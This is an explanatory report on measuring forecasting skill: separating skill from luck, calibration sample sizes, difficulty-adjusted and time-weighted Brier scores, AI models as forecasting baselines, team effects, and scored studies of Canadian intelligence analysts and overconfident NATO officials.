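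Skill is harder to tell from luck when more people compete. In Aldous's simulations, a contest of 100 questions compares two people fairly well. Someone who is typically 10 points off beats someone 15 points off 78% of the time, and someone 20 points off 92% of the time. But when Aldous simulated a contest with 300 people, whose typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won.

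This happens because the best contestants all give nearly the true probabilities and so get nearly the same score. Those who are about 10 points off err in many different ways. Most of them score worse, but a few happen to err mainly toward the actual outcomes, and one of those few wins. If all 100 events have even chances, a perfect forecaster's squared gaps add up to exactly 25, while Aldous expects the luckiest of 300 contestants to get about 23.

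This result depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous gave every contestant an error of at least 15 points, better forecasters won more often, though still less often than one might expect. The simulation also assumes that contestants err independently. As Aldous acknowledges, real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so the winner of a real contest may rank higher in skill than the simulation suggests. Still, coming first out of 300 is much weaker evidence of skill than it sounds.

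Forecasting tournaments generally name the entrant with the best total score as the winner, as does Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. *WOMAC* (2025) criticizes this rule as inefficient when outcomes are noisy and proposes a different way to run such contests.

If 20 employees are equally skilled and their luck is independent, the top scorer will typically finish almost two standard deviations better than the group's average. That lead would look like skill to anyone who ignored the number of people compared. An organization can test for this by choosing the apparent leaders on one batch of questions and scoring them again on a new batch.

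### Why calibration takes longer

An overall score uses every forecast at once, but each bin of a calibration curve holds only some of them, so luck affects it more. If events in a bin happen with frequency f and the bin holds n forecasts, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)/n). Roughly twice that gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points:

| Stated probability | 10 forecasts | 30 forecasts | 100 forecasts |
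|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±31 | ±18 | ±10 |
| 70% | ±28 | ±16 | ±9 |
| 90% | ±19 | ±11 | ±6 |

If a perfectly calibrated person says 70% ten times, anywhere from five to nine of the events could easily happen. Ranges like this are approximate, especially for small groups of forecasts near 0% or 100%.

The manager made ten forecasts at 90%, and seven of the events happened. A perfectly calibrated person would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time. If the manager had made thirty forecasts at 90% and 21 of the events had happened, the chance would be about 0.2%.

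Luck also inflates the miscalibration part of the Brier score, because squaring makes chance deviations in either direction add to it. With only ten forecasts in each of the manager's three bins, a perfectly calibrated person would average a miscalibration figure of (0.09 + 0.24 + 0.16)/30 = 0.016. The manager's was 0.017, about what luck alone would produce. The statisticians Ferro and Fricker developed a correction that reduces this bias, and *Simulations evaluating resampling methods for causal discovery* (2019) uses the corrected figure instead of the standard one.

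A small record gives a better test of overconfidence if the scorer pools the bins. The scorer treats each 20% forecast as an 80% forecast that the event will not happen, then counts how often the likelier side came true. The manager's probabilities imply 9 + 6 + 8 = 23 correct calls out of 30, and the manager made 20. Chance typically shifts that count by 2.2, so a shortfall of three only suggests overconfidence. Over 100 forecasts at the same rates, the shortfall would be ten and the typical shift from chance about four, which is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence.

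### How stable forecasting skill is

If good forecasting were only luck, people who did well on one set of questions would do no better than anyone else on the next. Mellers and colleagues tested this with 743 volunteers from the Good Judgment Project, comparing each person with others who had answered the same questions. They identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had answered an average of about 15. Over the remaining 174 questions, which ran until the end of the second year, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart. Some of that gap reflects training and teamwork, which only some volunteers had, rather than personal ability.

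In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) randomly split the questions answered by each of 515 project volunteers into two halves of about 21 questions each. Volunteers' accuracy on one half correlated at 0.74 with their accuracy on the other. The correlation for calibration alone was 0.67, which is consistent with calibration being harder to measure.

A correlation of 0.74 from so few questions is compatible with MacKay's arithmetic. These volunteers varied widely in ability, and separating a very good forecaster from a poor one takes fewer questions than separating two good ones. The random halves also came from the same months, when a person's effort and working habits were much the same.

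Skill looks less stable from one season to the next. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between people's places on the project's leaderboards in successive seasons. In the project's prediction markets, where people traded on the outcomes and were ranked by earnings, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a higher year-to-year correlation of 0.65, citing Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*. The leaderboards may understate stability, because people received the median score on questions they skipped and the top 2% left for elite teams each year. All of these correlations are well above zero, but even 0.65 leaves room for many people to change places.

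The best-known test of skill against luck is the record of the superforecasters, who were selected for finishing in the top 2%. People selected for an extreme result usually do less well the next time because their luck does not repeat, an effect statisticians call regression toward the mean. If luck alone had put the superforecasters in the top 2%, only about one in fifty would have been there again a year later. According to AI Impacts, citing Tetlock and Gardner, roughly 70% kept their status from one year to the next. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. However, working in elite teams probably helped them, and the article concludes that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created.

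Skill also carries over between subjects, but imperfectly. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, the correlation between performance inside and outside a person's specialty was 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. A good record on sales forecasts is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that the same person will forecast lawsuits well.

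### Past accuracy compared with intelligence tests

An employer could skip the long wait for outcomes and give people a test. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting Forecaster Accuracy*, compared the two approaches using a later IARPA tournament, which recruited volunteers in 2018 and paid online workers in 2019. Before forecasting, people took tests of reasoning and political knowledge and answered questions about how they think. In 2018 this took 51 minutes on average. The researchers then used the test results, past forecasting performance or both to predict how accurate each person would be on later questions. The correlations between predicted and actual accuracy were:

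| Information used | 2018 volunteers | 2019 paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and traits | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past performance | 0.28 to 0.41 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| Both | 0.30 to 0.39 | 0.48 to 0.54 |

The ranges reflect three ways of calculating past accuracy. Once the researchers had a track record, adding the tests made almost no difference.

Past performance became a better predictor than the tests after the organizers had settled only 20 questions. In 2018, though, the useful information at that stage was mostly the number of forecasts a person had made, since more active people tended to be more accurate. Past accuracy became the better guide after about 40 questions. Tests are most useful for new recruits, who have no record yet.

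### What a manager can say after 20, 100 or 400 forecasts

The formulas above give a rough idea of what a record of each size can support:

| Settled forecasts | Margin of error of one person's score | Convincing gap between two people who typically disagree by 10 points | Margin of error at 70%, if the forecasts are spread evenly over five bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.08 | 0.045 | ±45 points |
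| 100 | ±0.04 | 0.02 | ±20 points |
| 400 | ±0.02 | 0.01 | ±10 points |

The margins for a single score are calculated for a perfect forecaster answering Aldous's mix of questions. The convincing gap applies when the manager chose which two people to compare before seeing any scores. It doubles if the two typically disagree by 20 points.

After 20 forecasts, a manager can responsibly point out only gross errors. If someone has said 95% ten times and been wrong five times, bad luck is not a plausible explanation, because a well-calibrated person would get five or more wrong in only about one of every 16,000 such sets of ten. Without errors that large, the record is too short to judge, and it would be wrong to promote or criticize anyone over the difference between Brier scores of 0.18 and 0.21.

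With 100 forecasts, the manager can tell whether someone is seriously overconfident overall, and which of two colleagues is better if they answered the same questions and the gap is large. The manager still can't rank everyone in a department, and can tell someone that their 70% forecasts are too high only if the error is about 20 points or more.

With 400 forecasts, smaller differences between colleagues become visible, and each part of the calibration curve is accurate enough to guide corrections. But somebody who records two forecasts a week needs almost four years to reach that number. By then the job and the questions may have changed, which makes it hard to compare that person's early scores with their later ones. If everyone on a team forecasts the same eight short-term questions each week, each member can reach 400 in a year.

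## How can better judgment be told apart from easier questions?

Suppose an analyst's Brier score falls from 0.22 one year to 0.18 the next. The analyst may have become a better forecaster, but the score could also have fallen because the questions were easier, the year was calmer, the analyst chose safer questions or made forecasts closer to the outcome, or a run of bad luck ended.

Someone who knows the exact odds of every event would score, on average, 0.22 on questions where the likelier answer has a 67% chance and 0.18 on questions where it has a 76% chance. So a change in the mix of questions can account for the whole improvement from 0.22 to 0.18.

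A calmer year can have the same effect. Suppose the analyst gives a 20% chance to each of 30 possible strikes at suppliers. The score is 0.22 if nine of the strikes happen and 0.18 if seven do, though the forecasts are identical.

Questions also get easier as more information arrives. On the first day of a quarter, the analyst might reasonably give only a 67% chance that sales will reach their target. Six weeks of orders might justify 76%. An analyst who starts forecasting in the middle of the quarter will therefore score better even if their judgment hasn't improved.

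An analyst who chooses the questions can also replace 20 out of 100 with near-certainties, such as whether the chief executive will still be in office next week. If the analyst gives each expected outcome a 98% chance and they all occur, the average score falls from 0.22 to 0.18, even if the other 80 forecasts are no better than before. Some people do this deliberately, but skipping questions that look confusing has a similar effect.

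Finally, the analyst may have been unlucky in the first year. Suppose a department averages 0.15, and its manager sends the five worst scorers, who averaged 0.22, on a course. If results in successive years have a correlation of about 0.4, as they did in the Good Judgment Project, and scores are as spread out as before, the five can expect to keep only 40% of their 0.07 deficit and score about 0.18 (0.15 + 0.4 × 0.07) the next year, even if the course has no effect. Regression toward the mean therefore makes almost any remedy for poor performers look effective.

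### The arithmetic of a year-on-year comparison

Even if the questions are equally hard on average in both years, luck can hide a real improvement. Suppose scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.25. The average over 100 questions then has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of 0.25/√100 = 0.025. Both years' averages vary by chance, so the standard error of the difference between them is larger:

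√(0.025² + 0.025²) = 0.035

The analyst's improvement of 0.04 is 1.1 times its standard error. If nothing had changed, chance would produce an improvement at least that large about 13% of the time. A true gain of 0.02 would be too small to distinguish from chance.

With N different questions in each year, the standard error of the measured gain is 0.25 × √(2/N). A gain of 0.02 equals two standard errors when there are 1,250 questions a year. Even then, a person whose true gain is 0.02 would measure below that threshold half the time. An 80% chance of passing it takes about 2,500 questions a year, and hardly anyone makes that many forecasts at work.

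Comparing the analyst with others who answer the same questions removes the luck they share. For example, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, compared them with prices on the betting site Polymarket for 16 races in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). The Alaska race was still undecided. If Mary Peltola won it, the superforecasters' average score would be 0.086 and Polymarket's 0.101, where lower is better. If Dan Sullivan won, the averages would be 0.108 and 0.130. The Alaska result could change the superforecasters' score by 0.022, but their lead by only 0.007.

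If subtracting other people's scores on the same questions reduces the standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.10, detecting a gain of 0.02 takes 200 questions a year instead of 1,250. But the analyst can then measure only improvement relative to those people.

### Scoring against the group

The simplest difficulty adjustment is to subtract the group's median score on each question. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, describe a version by Cultivate Labs, the company whose software runs Good Judgment Open:

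Adjusted score = (1/T) × Σ(person's score that day − group's median score that day)

T is the number of days the question was open. The sum covers only the days on which the person had a forecast in place, so other days count as zero. Negative scores are better than the median.

The method assumes that the group's skill stays the same. If three excellent forecasters join, everyone else's adjusted score gets worse. If the whole group improves by the same amount, nobody's score changes.

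Schuler and colleagues object to how the formula treats early mistakes. Suppose a question is open for two days and the event happens. Dana forecasts 25% on both days, while Eli forecasts 25% only on the second day. If the group's median score is 0.31 each day, Dana finishes 0.25 worse than the median and Eli only 0.125 worse, although Eli made the same mistake with more information. Anyone who expects to do worse than the median can therefore expect a better score by not forecasting at all.

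Standardizing goes one step further by subtracting the group's average score on a question and then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores on it. If the group averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a score of 0.20 becomes −1. On an easy question with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a score of 0.02 also becomes −1. This stops a few hard questions from dominating the results, but it assumes the two leads reflect equal skill. The second lead may only mean that someone said 14% when others said 20%. Like a skill score, a standardized score can reward dishonest forecasts.

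### Estimating difficulty and skill together

When people answer different but overlapping sets of questions, a statistical model can estimate each person's skill and each question's difficulty at the same time. The simplest such model, a two-way fixed effects model, treats each score as the sum of the person's skill, the question's difficulty and chance.

Suppose Ann and Ben answered last year's questions, and Ben and Cara answered this year's. Ann beat Ben by 0.02, and Cara beat Ben by 0.03. The model rates Cara 0.01 better than Ann, though they never answered the same question. This rating is right only if Ben was equally good in both years.

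Item response models, which come from educational testing, also allow skill to matter more on some questions than on others. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, used one to generate simulated forecasts. In their model, the probability that a forecaster typically gives to the correct answer is:

1 / (1 + e^(−s × (skill − difficulty + time)))

Here "time" stands for how much easier the question has become since it opened, and s for how strongly skill affects the forecast. On a new question of difficulty 0, someone with a skill of 0 assigns a 50% probability to the correct answer. Someone with a skill of 1 assigns it 57% if s is 0.3 and 82% if s is 1.5. When such a model is fitted to real forecasts, it gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from poor ones.

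These models count a question as difficult if people scored badly on it, whatever the reason. A question that was easy to think about but had a surprising outcome also counts as difficult, so adjusting for difficulty removes some of the bad luck that everyone shared. The models also assume that a person has the same stable skill in all their forecasts, which is doubtful for someone who forecasts both sales and lawsuits.

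No such model can separate better judgment from easier questions on its own, because the formula contains only the difference between skill and difficulty. If everyone's skill rises by 1, their forecasts change exactly as they would if every question became easier by 1. To tell whether a department has improved or the year's questions were easier, the scorer needs something that links the years, such as a forecaster known not to have changed.

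### Mixed topics

Splitting the score into discrimination and miscalibration would show what had improved, but the usual method needs a meaningful base rate (the share of events that happened). A set of questions about elections, epidemics and share prices does not have one, because the base rate depends on how the questions are worded. For example, "Will the minister resign?" and "Will the minister stay?" are the same question, but swapping one for the other changes the base rate.

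In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) solve this by shuffling the answers to each question many times, splitting the score after each shuffle and averaging the results. With yes-or-no questions, the base rate comes out near 50% however the questions are worded. They also weight the daily forecasts so that a question open for six months counts no more than one open for a week.

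They applied the method to four forecasting systems from the ACE tournament, each of which had answered the same 76 questions. On Brier's original scale, the results were:

| | Overall score | Discrimination (higher is better) | Miscalibration (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.353 | 0.607 | 0.198 |
| System 2 | 0.320 | 0.597 | 0.149 |
| System 3 | 0.333 | 0.573 | 0.138 |
| System 4 | 0.349 | 0.553 | 0.136 |

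System 1 had the worst overall score but the best discrimination. With System 4's calibration, it would have scored about 0.30 and won.

The method requires everyone to answer the same questions at the same times. It can explain why one of two colleagues scored better, but it does not correct for questions being easier in one year than in another.

### Early and late forecasts

Most events become easier to predict as they approach, so a person can improve an ordinary Brier score by waiting. An organization can prevent this by collecting everyone's forecasts at the same time, for example 90 days before the deadline. Tournaments usually let people make and update forecasts whenever they like, so their organizers need a score that accounts for timing.

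Schuler and colleagues propose a time-weighted Brier score. Each day's squared gap counts in proportion to how long the question has been open, so day 10 counts ten times as much as day 1. A day without a forecast counts as a forecast of 50%. Suppose a question is open for ten days and the event happens:

| Forecasts | Brier score on days with a forecast | Average over all days, with 50% for missing ones | Time-weighted score |
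|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for five days, then 90% | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| 90% for five days, then 60% | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.119 |
| Nothing for eight days, then 90% | 0.010 | 0.202 | 0.167 |

The person who waited has by far the best ordinary score and the worst time-weighted one.

Schuler and colleagues argue that a measure of foresight should give the least weight to the earliest forecasts, because late mistakes are less excusable and someone who was right early and wrong later was probably lucky at first. This is plausible if the aim is to identify skilled people. But a company that has to commit its budget in January needs good forecasts then, and should score those.

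The St. Gallen researchers tested their score on 414,168 scores from 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions in the Good Judgment Project. They recommend the time-weighted score as the default, partly because superforecaster teams' lead was about 50% larger under it than under the ordinary Brier score. This argument is somewhat circular because it assumes that a better measure must favor superforecasters more.

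The weights made little difference, since the time-weighted score gave almost the same results as a plain average that counted missing days as 50% forecasts. Most of the change therefore came from penalizing people for days without a forecast. In the researchers' simulations, the time-weighted score's advantage over the ordinary Brier score disappeared when they assumed that skilled people were no more prompt than others. In a workplace where people start late because they are busy, the time-weighted score would partly measure their workload.

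The choice of score also affected whether two popular methods, probability training and teamwork, appeared to help. Under the ordinary Brier score, each was associated with slightly better results, as in earlier studies. Under the scores that account for timing, neither had a detectable effect. Schuler and colleagues suggest that courses and meetings may delay people's forecasts. However, they tested so many relationships that they required 99.92% confidence for each, which makes small effects easy to miss. Their finding is therefore stronger evidence that the benefit depends on how foresight is defined than that training and teamwork don't help.

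### An AI model as a fixed baseline

An organization can compare its staff's judgment across years by having the same AI model answer every question the staff answer. If the staff's score falls from 0.22 to 0.18 while the model's falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the questions probably got easier. If the model's score stays at 0.21, the staff probably improved.

AI systems now forecast well enough to serve as a demanding baseline. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of ten professional forecasters at Metaculus and the ten best AI entrants on the same questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance.

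A dispute over a similar comparison shows the problem with comparing forecasters who answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. In the original comparison, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found that expert forecasters, known as superforecasters, beat the best AI model. Their forecasts from July 2024 are still the human standard, but newer AI systems have answered newer questions.

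*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) introduced a difficulty adjustment for comparing forecasters who answered different questions. For questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the adjustment subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. For questions generated from statistics, it uses a two-way fixed effects model. GPT-4.5, the leading AI model at the time, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them relied entirely on other AI models' results.

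The dispute began in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It cited several AI systems whose scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The institute acknowledged that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

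Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. It also pointed out that AI systems might be copying market prices. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts.

Good Judgment's objections weaken the claim about superforecasters working as they normally do. They don't apply to Wilson's comparison, in which both sides answered the same questions in the same season and also performed about equally well. But Good Judgment says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that it does not regard Metaculus's professionals as equivalent to its superforecasters.

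The scale used to publish the results caused a separate problem. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 on market questions, where higher is better, although none of their forecasts had changed. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced this to the formula:

Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average difficulty))

The superforecasters' adjusted score was the same on both dates. They had scored 0.0830 on 57 questions where the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. But the average difficulty of all the market questions on ForecastBench had risen by 37%, which lowered the index. An organization that wants to compare years should publish the difference between its forecasters' score and the market's.

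Dominus also found that subtracting the market's score overcorrects for difficulty. On questions where the market's Brier score was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. Moving to those harder questions would therefore improve that forecaster's adjusted score by about 0.033 without any improvement in judgment. The superforecasters happened not to benefit from this, given their mix of questions, but another group might.

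A model is a fixed baseline only if the organization keeps the same version, prompt and access to news. If it switches to the latest model each year, the standard rises. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year on the Brier scale, so a team would have had to improve by that much to keep its position relative to them. On Metaculus, the AI team trailed the professionals by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The gap shrank because the AI systems improved, but anyone who treated the AI team as a fixed standard would conclude that the professionals had become much worse.

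Keeping an old model creates the opposite problem. As its knowledge goes out of date, its score worsens, and the staff seem to improve by comparison. ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model's training data ended more than a year ago. An organization can replace a model safely by running the old and new versions on the same questions for a season and measuring the gap between their scores.

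A model used as a baseline also has to forecast the organization's questions well. When ForecastBench's own models were given market prices, they scored 68.1 on the index, but without the prices they scored 51.5, close to the score of 50 for always forecasting 50%. A question such as whether a company's new warehouse will open on time has no public market to supply a price. If employees consult the model before forecasting, their scores no longer measure their unaided judgment.

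### What changed in a team

A team's score can improve because its members got better, because its membership changed or because it found a better way to combine their views. To distinguish these, the team needs to record each member's forecast before any discussion, as well as its final forecast. Suppose two of a team's five members leave after the first year, and the questions in both years are equally hard:

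| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three members who stayed | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two who left, and their replacements | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average of the five members | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Team's final forecasts | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The team improved by 0.04, but none of the members who stayed got better. Half of the gain came from replacing two weaker forecasters. The other half came from combining views, which raised the team's lead over its average member from 0.03 to 0.05.

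A team that simply averages its members' forecasts will always do at least as well as its average member. On each question:

Average member's score = score of the averaged forecast + spread

The spread is the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and their mean. If three people say 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, they score 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which averages 0.117. Their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.027 is the spread. If everyone adopts the boss's forecast before writing down their own, the spread is zero and averaging doesn't improve the score.

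Who is on the team matters just as much. In Wilson's comparison, a team of the ten best AI entrants trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08. Team scores can also hide differences between individuals. The two teams of ten were nearly equal, but professionals took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually.

### An untreated comparison group

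The strongest evidence that a course or new procedure improved people's judgment comes from comparing them with similar people who did not receive it. Suppose the manager randomly chooses ten of the department's 20 worst scorers, who averaged 0.22, for the course. All 20 answer the same questions the next year. The ten who took the course average 0.17, and the other ten average 0.18. The course appears to have improved scores by 0.01, not the 0.05 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest. Easier questions, calmer news and regression toward the mean affected both groups.

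Choosing people at random matters because volunteers may be more motivated than those who decline, and managers tend to pick people they expect to succeed. The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters for their past accuracy, so their results can't show how much being in an elite team helped them.

Ten people per group is too few to confirm an effect of 0.01. If individual scores for the year have a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.03 × √(2/10) = 0.013. Each group would need 72 people for 0.01 to equal two standard errors. A small department can therefore detect only large effects, though adjusting for each person's earlier score helps somewhat. If withholding the course seems unfair, the manager can send half the people in January and the rest in July, and compare the two halves' forecasts in the months between.

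## How accurate are intelligence analysts and security officials when they are scored?

Few intelligence agencies score their own forecasts, and the studies that exist reach opposite conclusions. Canadian analysts who put forecasts into official reports were accurate but underconfident. Military officers and civilian officials from NATO and partner countries who took a quick survey were so overconfident that most would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

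### The Canadian reports

Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic intelligence for the Canadian government. According to the behavioral scientist David Mandel in *Policy Options* (2014), Barnes gave his analysts a fixed list of expressions with a number for each, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". The analysts recorded the numbers in internal versions of their reports but left them out of the versions that officials read. Barnes was already tracking outcomes when he met Mandel, who offered to do the statistics.

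Mandel and Barnes used reports that 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. Many of the judgments in them could not be scored:

| | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts, leaving out explanations and "if X, then Y" statements | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| After removing team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

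In one typical forecast, an analyst gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the division judged whether the forecast events had happened. As a check, both judged the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of them.

The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their discrimination was 76% of the uncertainty in the questions, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Tetlock's earlier study. This high discrimination explains the analysts' low Brier score of 0.074.

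Mandel and Barnes also scored the forecasts they had first left out, because omitting them could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. The Brier score remained good, rising to 0.090 when they counted unclear outcomes as partly true and to 0.097 when they treated forecasts with vague words such as "could" and "might" as 50%.

Senior analysts, most of whom had over four years in the job, were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The area under the ROC curve was 0.951 for senior analysts and 0.909 for junior analysts. Managers reviewed every forecast, and analysts usually consulted colleagues and other officials, so the scores don't measure how well each analyst would have forecast alone.

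On average, the analysts' probabilities were 7.6 percentage points too cautious. Forecasts that experts rated as harder were typically 10.6 points too cautious, compared with 4.4 for easier ones. The gap by importance was smaller, at 7.1 points for more important forecasts and 4.4 for less important ones. The Canadian pattern is unusual because in most research people are more overconfident on hard questions. Mandel and Barnes attribute it to accountability, since analysts have to defend their forecasts to skeptical managers and officials, and a confident mistake has the worst consequences when the issue is important. Still, the analysts usually committed to a direction, rarely giving probabilities between 40% and 60%.

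### Correcting the probabilities by formula

Because the analysts erred consistently in one direction, Mandel and Barnes could correct their forecasts afterwards. This is called recalibration. They used the formula:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the original probability, t is the corrected one and a controls the strength of the correction. If a is 1, the probability doesn't change. If a is larger than 1, every probability except 50% moves toward 0% or 100%.

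In terms of odds, the formula raises a forecast to the power of a. Mandel and Barnes tried values of a from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 gave the best calibration. With that value, a forecast of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes odds of about 11.2 to 1, or 92%.

The division's scale had only nine steps, with no 92% on it, so they also tried rounding each result to the nearest step:

| Original forecast | Formula | Nearest step |
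|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 25% | 8% | 10% |
| 40% | 29% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 71% | 75% |
| 75% | 92% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 100% |

The formula cut the average deviation from perfect calibration from 12.7% to 4.2%, and the rounded version cut it to 4.6%. The Brier score improves less, because miscalibration was only a small part of it. The formula lowers miscalibration from 0.016 to 0.002 and leaves discrimination unchanged, so the Brier score falls from 0.074 to about 0.060.

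Mandel and Barnes chose 2.2 because it worked best on these same 1,514 forecasts, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. Officials who have learned that "likely" from this division means "very likely" will correct the forecasts a second time if nobody tells them about the new procedure. The rounded version also turns 90% into certainty, so one miss among those forecasts would produce an infinite log score.

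### Were the questions easy?

In *Judging political judgment*, a commentary published alongside the Canadian study, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned against "apple-orange comparisons" with earlier research. Tetlock's experts had forecast anonymously, often five or more years ahead, whereas the Canadian analysts had to answer for their forecasts, 96% of which covered less than a year. Over similar periods, the best teams in the IARPA tournament had Brier scores like the Canadians'.

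Tetlock and Mellers also suspected that the Canadian questions were easy, since more than half of the forecasts earned a nearly perfect 0 or 0.01. Experts rated the difficulty of the forecasts afterwards, when hindsight could make an event that never happened look as if it had always been unlikely. For example, a rater might call it "easy" to predict that Chinese and Japanese forces would not clash fatally in the East China Sea by some date, even if the two countries had come so close that one nervous junior officer could have started a clash.

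The analysts also wrote their own forecasts. Their topics usually came from managers or officials, but they didn't have to predict particular events, as they would in a tournament. The 76% figure compares the analysts with someone who gives every event the same probability, so it doesn't show how much skill the forecasts required. A newspaper reader who knows that most countries don't start a war in any given six months would also beat that baseline. Nobody outside the division forecast the same events, so the study can't show how much the analysts' expertise added.

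In Mandel and Barnes's original data, underconfidence was greatest on the harder forecasts. This is partial evidence against easy questions being its main cause, because it should then have been greatest on the easier forecasts. Their second study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), covered 3,622 forecasts. They translated verbal probabilities into numbers for the 2,013 forecasts that were clear enough, and again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence.

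*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* includes two tests of whether easy topics explain the analysts' scores. Key judgments, the main conclusions of a report, were as accurate as the other forecasts, so the analysts had not earned their scores by padding reports with trivial predictions. Forecasts of 5% or less, or 95% or more, should have been the easiest, but they showed worse discrimination than the rest. These results make it less likely that obvious forecasts explain the scores. However, the tests compare the analysts' forecasts only with each other, so Tetlock and Mellers's objection to comparing the analysts' scores with tournament scores still stands.

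Tetlock and Mellers also point out that the Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, while the public does not. An analyst whose only error was missing the start of World War III could have an excellent score. This problem affects Tetlock and Mellers's own tournament research as well.

### A survey of 1,894 officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a much larger study. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 probability judgments at four military colleges in North America and Europe. Nearly three quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other departments. In most groups more than 90% of those invited took part, so the results don't come only from the officials who were most interested.

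Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 of the judgments were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

When officials gave statements a 90% chance of being true, only 57% were true. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have earned by always saying 50%. About one in six did worse than the expected score from choosing probabilities at random.

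These officials still gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence canceled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every judgment less certain.

The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that the statement they were shown was true. To test this, Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its opposite. Half might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them.

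A company that asks its staff only whether projects will succeed can't distinguish general overconfidence from a tendency to agree with the question. It could separate the two by asking half of the staff whether each project will fail instead. Friedman also recommends that analysts weigh several explanations at once. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets.

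### Two minutes of reading

Friedman tested a remedy for overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading about the results of earlier groups, including a calibration curve and the fact that almost everyone would have done better by being less certain. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions.

| | Without the reading | With the reading |
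|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.291 | 0.274 |
| Average distance of answers from 50% | 28 points | 23 points |

Because people were randomly assigned to read the material or not, the comparison is good evidence that reading it improved the scores. Friedman attributes 91% of the gain to greater caution, with a margin of error from 65% to 148%, so caution may explain all of the gain.

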